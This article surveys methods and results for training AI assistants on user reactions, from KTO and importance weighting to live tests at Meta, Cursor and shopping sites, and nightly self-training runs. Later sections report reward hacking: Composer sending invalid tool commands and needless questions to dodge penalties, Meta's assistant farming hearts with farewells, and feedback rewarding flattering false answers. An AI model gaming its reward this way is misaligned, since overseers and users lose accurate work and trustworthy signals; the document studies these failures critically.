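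Replies far from the baseline have little influence. With β = 0.1, a liked reply whose q is 50 below the baseline has about 1/38 the influence of one at the baseline. This protects the model from some careless ratings, because a thumbs-up for a reply to which the model now gives a very low probability may well be a mistake. But Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the method may also ignore examples that are important but hard to learn, which could include a rare, correct complaint about a group booking.

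In their experiments, KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs after they discarded up to 90% of the good replies. In another test, they kept only one reply to each prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. A language model acting as judge preferred the KTO model's replies to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the DPO model's replies. The margins of error overlap, but even a tie would mean KTO doesn't need pairs.

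These experiments mostly took their good and bad labels from existing preference datasets, counting the preferred reply in each pair as good and the other as bad. But a reply that lost a close comparison isn't necessarily bad, and customers' ratings are noisy in different ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for tests with models in real use.

When people disagree about the same reply, KTO with its default weights favours the majority. This helps if the minority pressed the wrong button, but it does harm if the majority is mistaken. For example, four customers in five might approve a reply that wrongly says their tickets are refundable, while the fifth, who has read the fare rules, rejects it.

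### Using conversations from an older model

By the time the airline has collected enough ratings, it may have changed the assistant. The old conversations still contain information about the new version, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by multiplying each conversation's contribution by

probability that the new model gives this reply / probability that the old model gave it.

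Suppose that when a customer changed the date, the old assistant asked for confirmation 80% of the time and searched immediately 20% of the time. In 1,000 logged conversations, it asked 800 customers to confirm, and half of them were satisfied. It searched immediately for the other 200, and 80% of them were satisfied. Overall, 56% of customers were satisfied.

The new assistant asks 40% of the time and searches at once 60%. Each conversation where the old assistant asked therefore gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each one where it searched at once gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted number of satisfied customers is 400 × 0.5 + 160 × 3 = 680, so an estimated 68% of customers would be satisfied with the new assistant. The developer can use the same weights in training, so that each old conversation affects the update in proportion to how often the new model would produce it.

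The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 200 customers who got the immediate search. The 1,000 weighted conversations are worth only about 500 unweighted ones. The weights for separate turns also multiply. If a conversation contains ten replies that the new model is three times as likely to give, its weight is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and it will outweigh almost everything else.

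Developers therefore often limit the weights, which makes training steadier but leaves some of the bias. Wang and colleagues' *OpenClaw-RL*, which trains an assistant on what follows each of its replies, stops encouraging a word once it has become 28% more likely than it was in the older version. Weighting can't help with a reply that the old assistant never gave, because there are no reactions to it. Weighting also requires the old model's probabilities, which the airline won't have if it bought the old assistant from a company that keeps them private.

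### Turning a complaint into a better reply

Since a complaint often shows how to fix the reply, Jin and colleagues used complaints from WildChat to produce pairs of replies for DPO. They gave the assistant its earlier reply and the user's next message and asked it to revise the reply. They used the revision as the preferred reply and the original as the rejected one. They also had the model summarise each user's preferences from past conversations and added the summary to the prompt, to teach it to adapt to different people.

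They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared this training with a control in which the model wrote a new reply without seeing the complaint or its earlier attempt. OpenAI's o3 then simulated each user, choosing between the trained model's replies and the original ChatGPT ones. The table gives the share of these comparisons won, along with results on two standard tests of how well a model answers requests.

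| Training | Simulated user's choice | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New replies written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Revisions guided by the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The full method raised the first score by 19.5 points, but the control gained 13.8 of those without the complaints. On the other two tests, the complaints added only 0.5 and 1.2 points. These differences may still overstate the value of the complaints, because the control also lacked the earlier reply. The complaints seem to have helped the model suit particular users more than they improved its answers in general. Ten participants preferred the complaint-trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time, but the published results don't include a comparison with the control, which would have been more informative.

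Most of the benefit also depended on a judge. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that looked unsuitable for other reasons. With this filtering, they report gains of 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on the standard ones. Without it, training on complaints improved the scores by only 2.5 and 3.3 points. An airline that trained on every objection would probably see gains closer to the smaller figures. But if the reward model has no information about the fare rules, the filter may discard a correct revision because it is less reassuring than the original.

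The variety of users mattered too. Training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten.

The WildChat users in this experiment had been talking to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from the Llama model before making the pairs. The model was therefore not learning from its own users, and each complaint was about a different reply from the one it was supposed to correct. If a user had objected that ChatGPT's essay was too short, for example, the Llama essay might already have been long enough.

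Jin and colleagues also tested the method on mathematics and science, where it raised the average score on four tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. In these tests, a program stood in for users. It used human annotators' earlier marks to point out the first wrong step in a solution, which few real users can do as reliably.

### Comparing the model's probabilities before and after the user's message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the next message without writing a new reply. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible token a probability. The method takes the reply that the user received and calculates the probability of each token twice, first as the model originally saw the conversation and then with the user's next message added to the prompt. The score of token number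 i is

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where x is the conversation before the reply, o is the user's next message and y_<i is the part of the reply before that token.

Suppose the assistant offers a flight on the 12th and the customer writes "No, the 19th". If seeing this message lowers the model's probability for "12th" from 0.40 to 0.10, that token scores log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39, and training makes it less likely in similar conversations. If the probability of the correct airport's name rises from 0.50 to 0.90, that token scores log(0.90/0.50) = +0.59 and becomes more likely. A thumbs-down would have penalized the assistant's whole reply, including the correct airport.

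The method depends on how the model interprets the user's next message. In the researchers' examples, the scores were close to zero when that message was unrelated to the reply, so a customer who moves on to ask about baggage does little harm. But a customer who sees the fares for the 12th and only then decides on the 19th has sent a relevant message that isn't a complaint. After reading it, the model would probably still assign "12th" a lower probability, and training would then penalise a reply that was correct when the assistant gave it.

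Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because they contained signs of feedback. They also trained one model on the same number of randomly chosen conversations. The table shows the scores of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after, selected chats | 8B after, random chats |
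|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on all five tests with the selected conversations. The smaller one improved much more on general requests but got worse at mathematics and coding, where its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when the model is already good at understanding what a user's reply implies. Two 7-billion-parameter models from another family mostly improved by less than two points. With random conversations, the larger model gained less, and its mathematics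 and coding score fell by 0.6 points.

Imitation of the logged replies doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers trained the smaller model to copy those replies, its score on general requests dropped from 37.9 to 18.9. Repeating the training with the users' messages shuffled between conversations, as Kreutzer and colleagues did with star ratings, would help measure how much the content of the messages contributes.

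These conversations also came from other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their token probabilities were not available, so Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use importance weighting and instead used a biased version of their method. The results show that old logs can improve a model, so an airline could use its logs to train a new assistant before any customer uses it.

In a separate experiment, the smaller model did learn continuously from reactions to its own replies. It adapted to a user who liked short, casual answers, and after only 50 exchanges a judge preferred its replies to the untrained model's over 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adjusted. But another Qwen3 model played both the user and the judge. It always reacted according to a written list of preferences, and it never left without replying, as a real customer might.

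Like any method that relies on the user's reaction, this one misses errors that users don't notice, and it can reinforce errors that they like. Suppose a customer insists that a cheapest-class ticket is refundable. A model inclined to agree will assign its correct answer a lower probability after reading the objection, and training will then make that answer less likely for other customers. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' messages may reward misleading replies, and that some users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt.

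### Combining a score with a hint

*OpenClaw-RL* trains on both the judge's score for each reply and the hint that the judge sometimes draws from the user's next message. The method adds the hint to the prompt and compares the model's token probabilities with and without it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the user's full message. It then adds a loss based on the score to a loss based on the hint, weighting them equally by default.

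The score is available more often than the hint, since a reply like "that's wrong" contains no hint, but the hint identifies which words to change. A poor hint can make training unstable by pushing the model towards words it would hardly ever use. Wang and colleagues therefore generate several hints and choose the one that changes the model's most likely words least. They also limit each difference in log-probability to between −1 and +1 in the personal-assistant tests, so the fall in probability from 0.40 to 0.10 would count as −1 instead of −1.39.

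They tested the method with a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher, who shared one model but preferred different styles. They counted how many sessions it took for the model's first reply to satisfy a user three times in a row. The average was 10.3 sessions with both signals, 14.1 with the score alone and 29.7 with the hints alone.

Two programs that store notes about the user and add them to the prompt, without training the model, needed 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate copy of the model, both programs needed 15.1 sessions and the combined training needed 15.0. For one person's preferences, a written note worked about as well as changing the model, and a note is much easier to inspect or delete. Training avoids adding text to every prompt, and it did better when users shared a model, which is closer to the airline's situation.

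The simulated users' tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. So although the model learned while in use, it never met customers who change their minds, stay silent or thank it for a booking that was never made.

Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a system that keeps learning from its own users, but their experiment used a fixed set of old conversations and could not test this. Among the training experiments described here, the weekly cycle of Bai and colleagues comes closest to such a system, because people's reactions to each version of the assistant shaped the next one. However, those people were paid to compare replies and were not using the assistant for their own needs.

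## Results from systems used by real people

Several developers have trained systems on the reactions of their users, who were either paid participants or customers. Almost all report an improvement, but an increase in the signal that the developer rewarded is weak evidence that the system makes fewer errors.

### A telephone system that learned from its callers

In 2011, the usual methods needed around 100,000 dialogues to train a policy, so developers relied on simulated callers. Gašić and colleagues trained one on a few hundred real calls. Their system gave information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. The 252 callers were paid workers with set tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, then getting its address, phone number and postcode. After each call they pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The policy earned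 20 points for a reported success and lost one point per turn.

The policy at first chose at random among eleven kinds of action, and it changed after every call. It used a Gaussian process to estimate each action's value and the uncertainty of that estimate. At each turn it drew a random value from each action's estimated range and took the action with the highest draw. It therefore tried actions whose value was uncertain but seldom repeated ones that had clearly failed, which spared callers some bad conversations.

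After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as they did with a policy trained on a simulated user, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers continued for 24 days and 2,960 calls. Because they had set the tasks, they could also check whether the system had supplied everything each task required.

| | Random policy | Policy learning from callers | Policy trained in simulation |
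|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System completed the whole task | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Caller reported success after an incomplete task | 26% | 57% | 68% |

The middle column includes the early calls, when the policy was still poor. The last row matters most for the airline. Callers readily noticed failure when the system behaved erratically, but once it behaved sensibly they usually reported success even if something was missing. With the policy trained in simulation, callers reported success despite an incomplete task in about a quarter of all calls. Some of them had forgotten to ask for a detail, so the system was not always at fault.

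Ratings and completed tasks rose together at first, then diverged after about 1,500 calls. To find out how much the mistaken ratings mattered, Gašić and colleagues retrained the policy twice, once on 1,952 of the calls and once on only the 1,362 in which the rating agreed with the completion check. The second policy did better with a simulated caller, although it learned from 30% fewer calls.

This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, since callers' ratings turned a random policy into a usable one. The ratings gave roughly the same result as the simulator without the expense of building one, but they did not correct errors the simulator had left behind, so the result does not support the strong form.

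### Asking the user for a better reply

Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, trained a film-booking system first on corrections, in the manner of DAgger, and then on ratings. Before this training, the system identified every part of the user's request in 84.6% of recorded turns, but in only 50.5% when a user phrased requests in new ways. After 500 conversations with corrections, the lower figure rose to 67.5%.

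Despite the paper's title, a simulated user taught and rated the system. People took part only afterwards, reading 100 transcripts from each version of the system and scoring every turn from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.99 before the corrections, 4.38 after 1,000 corrected conversations and 4.60 after further training on ratings. The readers' scores were independent of the training reward, but the experiment doesn't show that real users could or would supply such corrections.

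In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues collected corrections from paid crowdworkers making small talk with a chatbot. The chatbot estimated from each message how satisfied the person was. If the estimate was low, it asked, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" If the estimate was high, it saved the person's message as an example of good conversation. Judging by the person's message worked much better than having the chatbot ask whenever it was unsure of its own reply, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.56 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

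The researchers tested the chatbot on conversations between two people, where it had to pick the real next message out of 20. When it started with 20,000 training examples, adding 60,000 corrections and 60,000 saved messages raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000 examples, its accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The score doesn't depend on users' satisfaction, so the chatbot could not have improved it by pleasing them. But the test measures how well the chatbot predicts human small talk, and people may not have enjoyed talking to it any more than before.

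Hancock and colleagues' results also allow a rough test of the strong form of the claim. Adding 20,000 corrections to the smallest training set raised accuracy to 35.0%, while adding 20,000 more examples of people talking to each other raised it to 36.2%. With 40,000 instead of 20,000, the figures were 36.7% and 39.1%. The human conversations therefore helped more per example, though the test used the same kind of conversation, which gave them an advantage. Corrections would still be the better choice if they cost much less to collect, which is plausible for a chatbot that already has users.

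Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting the corrections, so that the second half concerned its current mistakes, added 0.4 points. Training it to imitate its own replies that had apparently satisfied people reduced accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%.

### Unhelpful and hostile users

Paid participants mostly do as researchers ask, but the public may not. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) argues for public release anyway, because crowdworkers' conversations may not reflect what users want to talk about. Meta put the chatbot on a website open to adults in the United States and let them mark its messages as good or bad.

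Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, drew on more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback to train BlenderBot 3x, a successor to BlenderBot 3. About 30% of the users tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages good in ordinary conversations and 45% in hostile ones, so a chatbot that imitated its users, as Hancock and colleagues' did, would have learned from some bad messages too.

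Crowdworkers also judged samples of the chatbot's messages, with three people judging each message. The table compares their judgments with users' feedback in the part of the data that Xu and colleagues analysed.

| User's feedback on the message | Messages | Share crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
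| Other complaint | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

Across all four kinds of complaint, these figures imply that crowdworkers approved of almost half the messages users marked as bad. The complaints were still informative, because crowdworkers disapproved of only 17.5% of the messages without feedback. Some of the disputed complaints may have been fair, since a crowdworker reading the chat doesn't know what the user had hoped for.

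Xu and colleagues combined users' feedback with crowdworkers' good-or-bad verdicts in a reward model, rather than training the chatbot on the raw feedback. They used the reward model to label messages, then trained the chatbot to make good messages more likely and bad ones less likely. People other than the original users judged 94.4% of the new chatbot's replies good, compared with 85.3% of its predecessor's, so the result did not depend on users' own ratings. The gain of 9.1 points is not the effect of user feedback alone, because training also used the crowdworkers' verdicts.

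### Six rounds of a picture game

The largest improvement on an independent measure comes from a game in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), which paid workers played with an 8-billion-parameter model. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The person knew which three to five were the targets and described them, often over several turns, while the model selected and deselected shapes. The two players won if the model selected exactly the targets within 20 turns.

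The model first learned from 25 games between people. After each round of play, an untrained copy of the model classified the person's written response to each selection as positive or negative feedback. For example, "Good, now the dancer" would be positive and "not that one" negative. The researchers then retrained the model on all the selections that had received positive feedback. Its training included no ratings and no information about which games it had won.

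Over six rounds, the share of games the model won rose from 31% to 82%. Pairs of people won every game. To test whether players had become better at describing shapes to this model, Chen and colleagues brought back the original version during the last round. It won 33% of its games, which rules out practice by the players as the main cause of the improvement.

The success rate stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds, for reasons the researchers could not establish, then rose from 77% to 82% in the last round. They also compared training methods during the first three rounds, and the versions trained on both positive and negative feedback did worse than those trained on positive feedback alone. KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, did worst, and one version trained with it began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select". Chen and colleagues suspect that KTO works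 badly with repeated retraining.

This is strong evidence that a system can learn from ordinary reactions, though the conditions were close to ideal. The person sees each selection at once and has good reason to object to a wrong one, so the game has no equivalent of a user confirming something false or approving an error because it is flattering. The experiment took 7,230 games and cost $11,180. A comparison with a system trained offline on more games between people, bought with the same money, would have tested the strong form of the claim.

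### Meta's training on Love reactions

Outside the laboratory, the developer doesn't set the task and usually can't check whether the user succeeded. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the general assistant Meta AI on Love reactions. These are hearts users can attach to a message, and only about one message in a thousand gets one.

The researchers chose this signal because its meaning is clear and because it correlated with continued use. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often.

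The researchers first trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction (a heart). They trained it on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and raised the share of replies with Love reactions to 10% so that the model would see enough of them. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. But the model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward.

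They then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter assistant. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models based on hired annotators' preferences. Predicted Love reactions had a weight of 0 in one copy, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. During training, the assistant wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

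| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for both versions trained on Love reactions.

The published 95% confidence intervals correspond to gains of 0.7% to 18.7% for the middle version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the last. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can send many hearts, so they should probably be wider. The last version's gain is almost certainly distinguishable from zero, but the middle version's may not be.

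The assistant gained some of its Love reactions by saying goodbye. People often give this reaction as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant therefore learned to end conversations. It answered one greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting, and it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" became common in the version that gave Love reactions the most weight. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

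But the farewells cannot explain most of the gain. If replies with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, the extra ones would have raised the rate of hearts by about 2%, and it rose by 28%. Han and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a more positive tone. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people may have wanted a warmer assistant. But in a booking conversation, an assistant that asks half as many questions could easily choose the wrong date more often.

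This live test measured Love reactions, the same signal that training rewarded. It shows convincingly that training on Love reactions produces more of them, but it provides no evidence that the assistant made fewer errors of any other kind. The helpfulness and safety scores, which came from reward models, both fell. Han and colleagues favoured the middle version as the better compromise. They also suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, which they had not yet tried.

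### Newer live tests

Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, used user feedback more cautiously for their social chatbots. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies to real users' conversations by how engaging they were. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta compared eight new versions with a baseline in seven-day tests on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight increased both the breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%.

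Users' behaviour was the outcome measured here but only a minor part of the training, so the test kept the two largely separate, unlike the Love experiment. The result is stronger evidence for training on real conversations than for using users' reactions as a reward. Nie and colleagues call the use of such reactions in reinforcement learning an open question. Engagement is also a poor measure of correctness, because a chatbot can hold people's attention with answers that are false or bad for them.

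*AIGQ* (2026) reports a cleaner test of live feedback, using a system that suggests search queries on the home page of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The ten-day test compared the system with and without daily updates based on users' clicks, and the updates increased the share of suggestions that people clicked. Since only the updating differed, the feedback must have caused the gain, which few of the other studies can establish. But clicks were also the reward, so the test measured what the system was trained to increase. In a separate 30-day test, the whole system raised orders by 10.31%, but that figure doesn't show how much the daily updates contributed. Suggesting a search is also far simpler than holding a conversation.

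In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) also tested their method on live traffic, in a code-completion tool that more than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used each day. When the tool offered a suggestion, software recorded the code the programmer eventually left there. A language model cut this code to the length of one suggestion, and the completion model learned to produce the shortened version. The main training set had 50,000 such examples.

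Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. The five-month figures are a before-and-after comparison from a period when the researchers kept improving their methods, so changes in the product or its users could account for part of the rise.

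The model was not trained to maximize acceptance, so acceptance is a somewhat independent outcome. However, a model can raise it by making no suggestion in difficult cases, and the training included examples where that was the right response. The model's share of all code written inside the company also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so withholding suggestions can't be the whole explanation. Neither measure would reveal a bug that the programmer overlooked. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround that the model then learns to copy.

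Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, worked with a real shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They trained the model on logs, first rewarding it for ranking the purchased product near the top, then using customers' next messages in much the same way as Kleine Buening and colleagues. They did not test the trained model on live traffic, but in 698 held-out sessions it ranked the purchased product first 42.1% of the time, up from 26.8%. As judged by a language model, it resolved 60.2% of customers' objections, up from about 55%.

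The ranking test applies the training reward to new sessions. It also partly measures agreement with the old assistant, because customers bought their products after seeing that assistant's recommendations. Whether customers would buy more or be happier with what they bought remains untested.

### New versions of Cursor's model every five hours

The makers of the coding tool Cursor update their model far more often than Meta updated its chatbots. The model, Composer, edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours that begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Software turns users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's parameters. The developers then run their standard tests on the new version and release it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

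The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which avoids most of the problems with importance weights. Jackson and colleagues still found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress.

In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, error margins or test duration, and they don't state whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. The first two outcomes probably overlap with the reward, which comes from users' responses and partly from the model's edits, though they don't publish the full reward. Response time is a separate measure, but a faster model isn't necessarily more accurate, and speed alone could make users complain less.

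These modest gains came on top of extensive training in simulation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on many coding tasks in copies of the working environment. Cursor's announcement of the next version, *Composer 2.5*, attributes its improvement to larger-scale training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to send invalid tool commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. The developers had been discarding any example that contained an invalid command, so these attempts never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

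The other case involved clarifying questions. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The developers noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stop it.

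### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". Cursor's experience in simulation gives this some support. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, describes models that sometimes recognise a fake environment and try out tricks there.

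The two hacks are weaker support than they seem. The developers caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, and they don't explain how they discovered the broken commands. They had discarded the examples with broken commands, so users' annoyance at them couldn't have lowered the reward. Monitoring also works without users. During simulated training, Cursor noticed that Composer 2 was writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, and that it sometimes stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor added rewards to discourage such habits before releasing the model.

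In Meta's experiment, user feedback failed to correct a fault that every user could see. The version that produced the most needless farewells also received the most hearts. The researchers found the problem by reading replies and counting words. Users who disliked the farewells could not subtract a heart, and the reward model treated replies that annoyed users the same as replies that left them indifferent.

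Hidden errors are a harder case for Cursor's argument. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but lets an attacker read other people's data. The programmer tests it, sees no problem and keeps the edit. Both of Cursor's user measures improve, and nobody reports a bug. Users would also miss a false booking confirmation.

Users may resist the correction of errors they like. A programmer attached to a bad design will probably keep code from a model that agrees with the design and complain to one that objects. Live comparisons between versions of a model can then favour the worse one, as OpenAI's did before an update in April 2025.

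Jackson and colleagues argue that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward "truly captures what users want". Users' immediate reactions may meet that condition for the date fault, because users can see it. If an assistant learned to avoid the penalty for that fault by asking "Are you sure?" after every message, it would irritate passengers, and their complaints would reach the developer within hours.

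Waiting longer would expose some of the hidden errors, because a programmer who discovers the security flaw will eventually replace the code. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished result. But most of Composer's current feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. If the airline updated its assistant as often as Cursor does, it could have made 67 updates before a passenger discovered a false booking at the airport two weeks later.

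## What goes wrong when the learning is repeated

An airline that updated its assistant every five hours would train each new version on the previous version's conversations. A bad habit from one update would appear in the data for the next and could grow with each round. This can happen because the software misreads customers' reactions, for example by taking a polite goodbye for approval. It can also happen when the software reads the reactions correctly but customers prefer the worse answer. More accurate reading only helps with the misreadings. If customers like hearing that their tickets are refundable even when they aren't, more accurate reading will make the assistant learn that false answer sooner.

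### A shopping assistant that trains every night

The picture game that Chen and colleagues studied ran for six rounds of training. Sirisilp Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* follows small language models for up to 365 rounds. It reports 127 runs, in which a model worked by day and trained at night. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated shop with 1,000 products. Each day the model received 30 shopping requests. For each one, it searched and browsed until it bought something or ran out of its 15 steps, and then a simulated shopper reacted. A judge chose which attempts the model should learn from, and that night the model trained to reproduce them, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. A regular test on 50 other requests scored the model from 0 to 100 on how well its purchases matched the requests.

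Kongsilp compared five ways of choosing the lessons. The table gives average scores for runs with shoppers who reacted plainly to what the model bought. An untrained model scored about 13.

| What chose the lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 62 | 63.2 |
| The shopper's verdict, read without error | – | 41.6 |
| A separate model that read the shopper's reaction | – | 39.7 |
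| The model itself | 55 | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the shopper's words | 45 | 23.1 |
| Nothing (no training) | – | 14.2 |

When the model judged its own work, it learned almost as fast as it did from the true outcome, then lost most of what it had gained. All nine self-judging runs scored lower on day 14 than on day 7. To find out whether scores would recover, Kongsilp ran five more for a year, in which the model could see the shopper's words when it judged itself. These runs peaked at 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 for nearly the whole year. Kongsilp also tried four ways of storing the new learning in the model, and the decline appeared with all of them.

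Learning from failed attempts is the obvious explanation, since 17% to 47% of the attempts that self-judging models accepted were failures. But the share of failures only weakly separated the good self-judging runs from the bad ones, so something else may have contributed. The comparison with the true outcome is also imperfect, because with every other judge, the model retried failed tasks and was trained on the difference between the two attempts.

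### When thanks for trying become a lesson

The separate reader of reactions was a second small model that was given the shopper's request and reaction but not the shopping model's actions. With plain-spoken shoppers, four of its five runs ended between 34 and 59, although none had learned from more than seven attempts.

Kongsilp then made the shoppers more realistic. They might praise a purchase, complain, move on without comment, or give up politely. A second version of the reader, trained on a larger model's interpretations of about 48,000 reactions, did well in two of five runs, reaching 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered. That night, each had learned from between one and three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the shopper thanked it for trying. One shopper asked for men's loafers under $60, got nothing, thanked the model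 warmly and left. The reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. An untrained model buys nothing on about 80% of tasks, or 24 of the day's 30. The simulated shopper gives up politely on about half of those, which makes 12 polite exits. In a later test on recorded reactions, the second reader mistook 15.8% of polite exits and polite complaints for success. At that rate, about two of the 12 would become lessons on the first night. Real successes are rare at that stage, so two bad lessons can be most of what the model learns. The model then buys even less, which produces more polite exits to misread. A weak assistant is especially vulnerable because most of the thanks it receives come after failures, as in the earlier calculation.

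The third version of the reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it was. It misread 1.0% of the polite exits and complaints. By the same calculation, that is about one bad first-night lesson for every eight runs. One of its five runs collapsed after a single misread exit on the first night. The other four scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that models reached with the true outcome.

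When Kongsilp extended those four runs to 60 days, their scores dropped to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, about the level of the self-judging runs. An airline that tried such a system for only two weeks would have missed this decline. Misreading is an unlikely cause, because only 2% to 10% of the runs' lessons were failures. A shortage of lessons doesn't obviously explain the decline either. The stricter reader gave the model about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 from the true outcome, but runs with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. To test whether the shortage matters, Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

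### How much the share of failures explains

Runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. Across 97 runs of 14 days each, the rank correlation between the two was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every run with a larger share of failures ended lower. Leaving out the runs that learned from the true outcome weakens this to −0.61. The correlation is also partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept.

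Comparing the runs by their first night is fairer, because they all start at about the same level. Of the 20 main runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted a lesson and ended at 6, and the other 12 ended at 28 or higher.

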